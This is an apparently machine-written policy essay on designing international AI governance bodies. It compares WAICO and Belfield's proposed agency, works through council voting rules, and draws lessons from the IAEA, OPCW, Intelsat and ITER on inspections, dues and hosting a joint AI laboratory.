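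WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026). RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. A council makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the organisation's purpose and its seat in Shanghai, but no voting rule or method of choosing a head.

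China proposed WAICO, hosts it and is by far its strongest AI power. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's attempt to lead on AI governance would lack traction without its impressive models. If members come to depend on those models, China will have considerable influence in WAICO however the council votes. At the launch, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

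In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would develop safeguards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. It would grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes, most of them in the United States and allied countries. A second agreement would let a country import advanced chips only if the agency had certified that country's regulation of the most capable AI. Belfield describes the phases for building these institutions in some detail, but the paper has no section on how members would vote, who would lead the agency or where it would be based.

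Those omissions matter because whoever controlled certification under the chip agreement could decide which countries were able to build advanced AI. Even if the vote on certification were fair, the countries that make the chips could refuse to sell them. Zeng and colleagues complain that some states already use export controls for strategic advantage and that this makes others less willing to cooperate. For China to accept such an agreement, the exporting countries would probably have to promise to supply every certified member.

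| Initiative | Main job | Would it include both rivals? | Votes, head and seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Exchange views and report incidents | Yes | No permanent body |
| Guterres's framework | Safety measures, testing and oversight | Only if both accept it | Open |
| Paris Call | Outside testing and incident alerts | No, neither signed | A declaration, not an organisation |
| WAICO | Standards and access to AI | No, only China | A council decides; seat in Shanghai |
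| Belfield's agency | Safeguards and shared benefits | Possibly, but it would start mostly among US allies | Open |

### What capture means for each job

A scientific panel produces reports, so a member would capture it by choosing the experts or editing what they write. The UN's AI panel allows each country at most two of its 40 experts. But the secretary-general draws up the list of experts that the General Assembly approves, so a government that can veto candidates for secretary-general has some indirect influence over who chooses the experts.

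Standards can be worth a lot of money. A member could capture a standards body by getting it to adopt rules that fit its own companies' products, so that everyone else has to redesign theirs. Companies supply much of the expertise and have more people to send to meetings than most governments do. The damage is limited while the standards are voluntary, as with Huawei's plan for new internet protocols at the ITU, but it grows if governments write the standards into law or make them a condition of aid.

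An inspectorate would be captured if one member repeatedly decided where inspectors looked or what they reported. It could then clear one side's data centres while finding fault with the other's. Members would also worry about leaks, even from honest inspections, because an inspector in a data centre might learn how a company trains its models or where an attacker could do the most damage.

Joint development of advanced AI has the highest stakes, because the model itself would be a source of power. The country that physically controlled the computers could use the model for its own armed forces or companies and shut its partners out. This might happen only once and so not count as capture, but it could still do more harm than decades of biased decisions at a standards body.

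Belfield would have one agency both promote AI and monitor it, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. The combination helped attract developing countries to the IAEA, and access to chips and models could do the same for an AI agency. But the staff could come under pressure to go easy on a country whose cooperation they need for their promotion work. Separate budgets, and separate officials to sign the inspection reports, would reduce that pressure.

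### The case for starting with allies

Belfield's most ambitious plan leaves China out at first. The United States and its allies would set up a joint project with companies to train the most advanced models. They would begin with a pilot, increase the investment gradually, then bring in the remaining projects, and make agreements with adversaries last.

Belfield argues that an allied project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than the likely alternatives, which are huge projects run by single companies or single governments. Allies could probably also agree on a charter faster than rivals, because they already share intelligence and coordinate some export controls. They might find it easier to settle what the model should refuse to do, whether governments may use it for surveillance, and who may see its training data, any of which rivals could argue about for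 years.

The satellite organisation Intelsat is a good precedent for setting up an international body quickly. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded it in August 1964, and its first satellite was in orbit by the following April. ITER took 21 years to get from the Geneva summit to a signed agreement. But an American company, Comsat, at first held 61% of Intelsat's votes and managed the system. The other members disliked this, and a new agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40% of the votes.

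The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat in its early years, and in 1971 it and its allies agreed to set up a rival system, Intersputnik. Two satellite networks could coexist without much danger, but two blocs racing to build the most powerful AI would be more worrying, especially if each believed the other might use it for military advantage. Belfield expects an allied project to be non-adversarial, but the countries outside it may not see it that way.

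The allies would also need protection from the United States. They have some bargaining power because the chip supply chain runs through their territory. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Belfield notes that many steps in the chain have only one to three suppliers. If allies supplied essential equipment in return for votes and access to the model, the United States would find it hard to ignore them. That power would fade once the United States had a stockpile of chips or its own suppliers, so the allies would have to get their rights into the charter at the start.

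The United States might prefer an allied project even if it thought a broader body would be safer, because it would give up less. But an allied charter could at least avoid making later expansion harder by stating in advance what a new member would have to do and which votes it would get. China would then know the terms of joining, and the existing members could not keep making them stricter.

### A council with fifteen seats

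What a bloc can do on a council depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose an AI body has 15 council seats. The United States and its allies hold six, China and its partners hold four, and unaligned countries hold five. The table assumes that each group votes together and that the two blocs disagree.

| Rule | Votes needed | US group | China group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a decision by simple majority | 8 | Needs 2 unaligned votes | Needs 4 unaligned votes |
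| Pass a decision by two-thirds | 10 | Needs 4 unaligned votes | Cannot pass it, even with all 5 |
| Block a two-thirds decision | 6 | Can block alone | Needs 2 unaligned votes |
| Stop an inspection | 12 | Cannot stop it, even with all 5 | Cannot stop it, even with all 5 |
| Keep an inspection going | 4 | Can do so alone | Can do so alone |

Under a simple majority, either bloc can win by attracting unaligned votes, but this is much easier for the American bloc. If each unaligned country were equally likely to support either side, the United States would win 81% of contested votes and China 19%. China would have good reason to reject this rule, and both powers would have good reason to offer unaligned members money, chips or access to models.

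A two-thirds rule would favour the United States even more, although it looks more cautious. The American group could block any proposal by itself, while China's group would need two more votes to do so. By the same calculation, the American group would pass 19% of its contested proposals and China's group none. The council would do nothing in most disputes, which would suit whichever country preferred no rules.

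Abstentions change the result again. If the five unaligned members abstained and the two-thirds rule counted only votes cast, a proposal would need seven of the ten votes. The American side would be one short, and China's four votes would be enough to block it. A charter that says only "two-thirds" therefore leaves open whether abstentions count toward the total, which can decide the outcome.

Equal blocs would help. If each of the three groups had five seats, either power would need three unaligned votes to win a simple majority and one to block a two-thirds decision. The Soviet Union suggested a similar division for the IAEA's board in 1961. The United States would probably object that its allies include more of the countries that build AI or supply the equipment for it.

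The body could also keep the 6–4–5 division but require nine votes, including at least two from each bloc. The United States would then need two votes from China's group and one unaligned vote, while China would need two from the American group and three unaligned ones. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a similar rule. If its members can't reach consensus on faster cuts in a listed chemical, they need two-thirds of those voting, including majorities of both developed and developing countries.

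Separate majorities would protect both blocs, but they would also let three of the four members in China's bloc, or five of the six in the American bloc, stop a decision. It makes sense to reserve them for decisions that could tilt the whole body toward one side, such as appointing the head, setting the budget scale and changing the charter. A simple majority could decide routine business. The charter should let countries change groups, because otherwise the groups will keep reflecting the alliances that existed when it was written.

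Inspections need a different rule because each side wants to be able to check the other. If stopping an inspection takes 12 of the 15 votes, any four members can keep it going. The American and Chinese groups can then each have the other side's data centres inspected, and neither can stop an inspection of its own, even if every unaligned member votes with it.

The rule needs adjusting if the accuser and the accused may not vote, as at the OPCW. Only 13 members could then vote, and if stopping the inspection still took 12 votes, two members could keep it going. If stopping it took 11 votes, three members would be needed to keep it going. China's group would have three votes left if China or one of its partners had requested the inspection.

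With such a low bar, a government could request one inspection after another to slow down a competitor or learn its methods. The charter could give each member a fixed number of requests a year and charge members for any that the council later finds abusive. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its council to consider such a charge.

Real members would not always vote with their group. France abstained when the United States moved against Bustani at the OPCW, and if one member of the American group of six defected, the group could no longer block a two-thirds decision alone. The figures show how much each power could do if its friends stayed loyal, which is what a suspicious negotiator will look at.

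### What to copy, adapt or avoid

The table goes through a designer's choices in order. "Copy" means an existing rule would work mostly unchanged, "adapt" means it needs a change, and "avoid" means it has failed or would suit AI badly.

| Choice | Verdict | Rule for an AI body | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great powers' seats | Adapt | Guarantee seats to the leading AI states, but bar them from voting on their own cases | The IAEA's formula kept both superpowers on the board without a veto |
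| Abstentions | Copy | Count major decisions against all council members, so that an abstention never helps a proposal pass | The OPCW's council does this |
| Changing the seats | Avoid | Don't require ratification by two-thirds of members; review the seats every ten years | The IAEA's 1999 amendment is still not in force |
| Dismissing the head | Avoid | Don't leave the grounds unstated; require a hearing first and two-thirds of all members | 48 of the OPCW's 145 members removed Bustani |
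| Senior posts | Adapt | Spread nationalities across the top jobs, but tie no job to one country | The IAEA has kept giving its nuclear energy post to Russians |
| Dues | Adapt | Cap each country's share at 15% and hold a reserve | The Soviet Union proposed this ceiling for the IAEA |
| Payment in kind | Avoid | Pay inspectors in cash; use parts only in a joint laboratory, with spare suppliers | ITER's members can each hold up the machine |
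| Starting an inspection | Copy | Let it proceed unless a large majority stops it | The OPCW's challenge inspection |
| Routine visits | Copy | Inspect regularly, so that a visit implies no accusation | The OPCW's visits to chemical plants |
| Checking the results | Copy | Have at least two laboratories in different countries repeat the tests | The OPCW's sample analysis |
| Naming the violator | Adapt | Put the power in the charter from the start | The OPCW's members had to add it by a disputed vote |
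| Seat | Copy | Choose a small neutral host and give the body immunity and its own tribunal | The IAEA in Vienna |
| Legal form | Avoid | Don't incorporate the body under one great power's law | ICANN stayed a Californian corporation after its handover |
| Leaving | Adapt | Require a year's notice and keep inspection duties in a separate treaty | North Korea left the IAEA at once, but its safeguards agreement remained |
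| Failure to decide | Avoid | Don't let a deadlock empty an office; name a caretaker in advance | The WTO's appeals court has no judges |

Guaranteed seats are the most debatable of these rules. Russia's failure to win re-election to the executive councils of the OPCW and the ITU suggests that an unpopular great power could lose an elected seat. If China or the United States expected that to happen after a crisis, it might never join. But unaligned countries will ask why they should face elections when the strongest states keep their seats however they behave. Barring members from voting on their own cases partly addresses this objection.

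The cap on dues would also make the other members pay more in ordinary years. If the United States and China each paid 15% of the budget instead of 22%, the rest, including countries with no AI industry to inspect, would pay 70% instead of 56%. But if both countries stopped paying, the others would have to pay 43% more to fill the gap, rather than 79% more.

A levy on chips could supply some of the money instead. Charging $50 on each of two million advanced chips a year would raise $100 million, roughly the OPCW's budget. Only a few companies make such chips, so the levy would be easy to collect. But the inspectorate's income would rise with chip sales, as ICANN's rises with sales of domain names, and this would give it an incentive to please the industry. Putting any surplus into a reserve and letting the council set the budget separately would weaken that incentive.

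The two-thirds rule for dismissing the head need not apply to punishing members, because it could shield a guilty一one. The rules could let a simple majority of all members suspend a member that refuses inspectors, with the accused barred from voting.

### How AI differs from uranium and chemicals

Governments owned most of the nuclear material and technology that the IAEA's founders argued about, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI models. An international inspector has no direct authority over a company. The companies also have their own ideas about regulation, and in September 2026 Trump and several top executives reached an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

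The Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with a similar problem by requiring each member to pass laws that bind the companies on its territory. The American chemical industry's trade association helped work out the inspection rules and supported the treaty. AI might be simpler to regulate in one respect, because Belfield expects that regulators will need to watch only five to ten very large companies.

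But those companies usually have more to lose from a leak than a chemical plant does, since a stolen model could give a competitor most of the value of years of work. Belfield proposes that governments regulate their own companies while the agency monitors whether each national system works. This would keep more secrets within each country, but it would rely on regulators who may be close to the companies, so the agency would need the right to choose some sites at random and visit them itself.

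Software is also much harder to count than uranium. A model consists of numbers called parameters, or weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chatham House. At one byte each, they would fit on a single hard drive. Inspectors can detect a theft of uranium by weighing what is left, but copying a model leaves the original in place.

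Belfield proposes counting the chips used to train the most capable models. Training takes a huge number of them in large, power-hungry buildings, and few factories can make the chips. Each chip would get a unique identity in a register, and auditors would check a random sample. If 1% of the registered chips had gone missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Auditors could also send a chip a cryptographic challenge. A late answer would suggest that the chip was doing unreported work, without revealing what the work was.

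This would not catch chips that never entered the register. A count also doesn't show whether a company is training a new model or running an old one for its customers. Belfield accepts that the plan would become much less attractive if developers learned to do the same work with less computing power or to spread it over many sites.

Several governments have used 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as a threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability halved every year, matching a model trained at the threshold would take only an eighth as much three years later. A register would still reveal the largest projects. To find the smaller ones, inspectors would need whistle-blowers, intelligence from members and tests of finished models, and a great power could influence all of these more easily than a chip count.

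Charters also change more slowly than AI does. Belfield's September 2024 paper built on an American executive order that required companies to report their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order four months later. If negotiators had written the order's details into a treaty, they would have spent years trying to remove them.

The usual remedy is to put technical details in annexes that are easier to amend than the charter. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a change to the lists of chemicals takes effect if the council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. The OPCW first used this procedure to add the family of nerve agents used in the Salisbury poisoning. Even so, the change did not take effect until June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

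An AI body would have to change its rules more quickly. Its staff could update thresholds and test methods themselves, and the council could vote to overturn an update within, say, 30 days. That would give the staff more power, and members more reason to try to influence them. Each update could expire after two years unless the council renewed it, so that a rule adopted under pressure would not last indefinitely.

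Choosing a host country is a further problem for a joint laboratory, and the IAEA's solution would not fix it. Belfield estimates that the largest training run of 2030 could need a five-gigawatt data centre, which would use more than half as much electricity as Austria does on average. Small neutral countries can host inspectors' offices, but few could power such a project, and none could defend it against a great power. The most likely hosts are therefore the countries that the other members would fear most.

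The host could send in soldiers or pass a law ordering the staff to hand over the model weights, and legal immunity would not stop it. ITER's host is less tempted to seize the project, since a half-built fusion reactor has no immediate military use and no one can carry it away.

There are several partial defences:

- Members could divide the encryption keys among themselves, so that nobody could open a stored copy of the weights alone. But the computers have to decrypt the model to run it, and the host controls the building.
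- The chips could stop working unless members on both sides renewed a permit every few weeks. The host might find a way round the lock, and a member could also use it to halt the project in an unrelated dispute.
- Each rival could host one of two sites and keep a full copy of the model. Seizing one site would then gain less, but two sites would cost more and give spies two targets.

Giving every major member a copy would remove much of the reason to seize one, but it would also spread a dangerous technology to more governments, each of which would have to guard it. Belfield, citing a RAND study, wrote in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop organised cybercriminals, let alone a leading intelligence service.

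An inspectorate would avoid most of this danger because it needs no large store of chips or weights. If its host turned hostile, the staff could leave with their records and continue their work elsewhere. The United States and China could therefore agree to inspect each other's data centres long before either would trust the other with a shared model.
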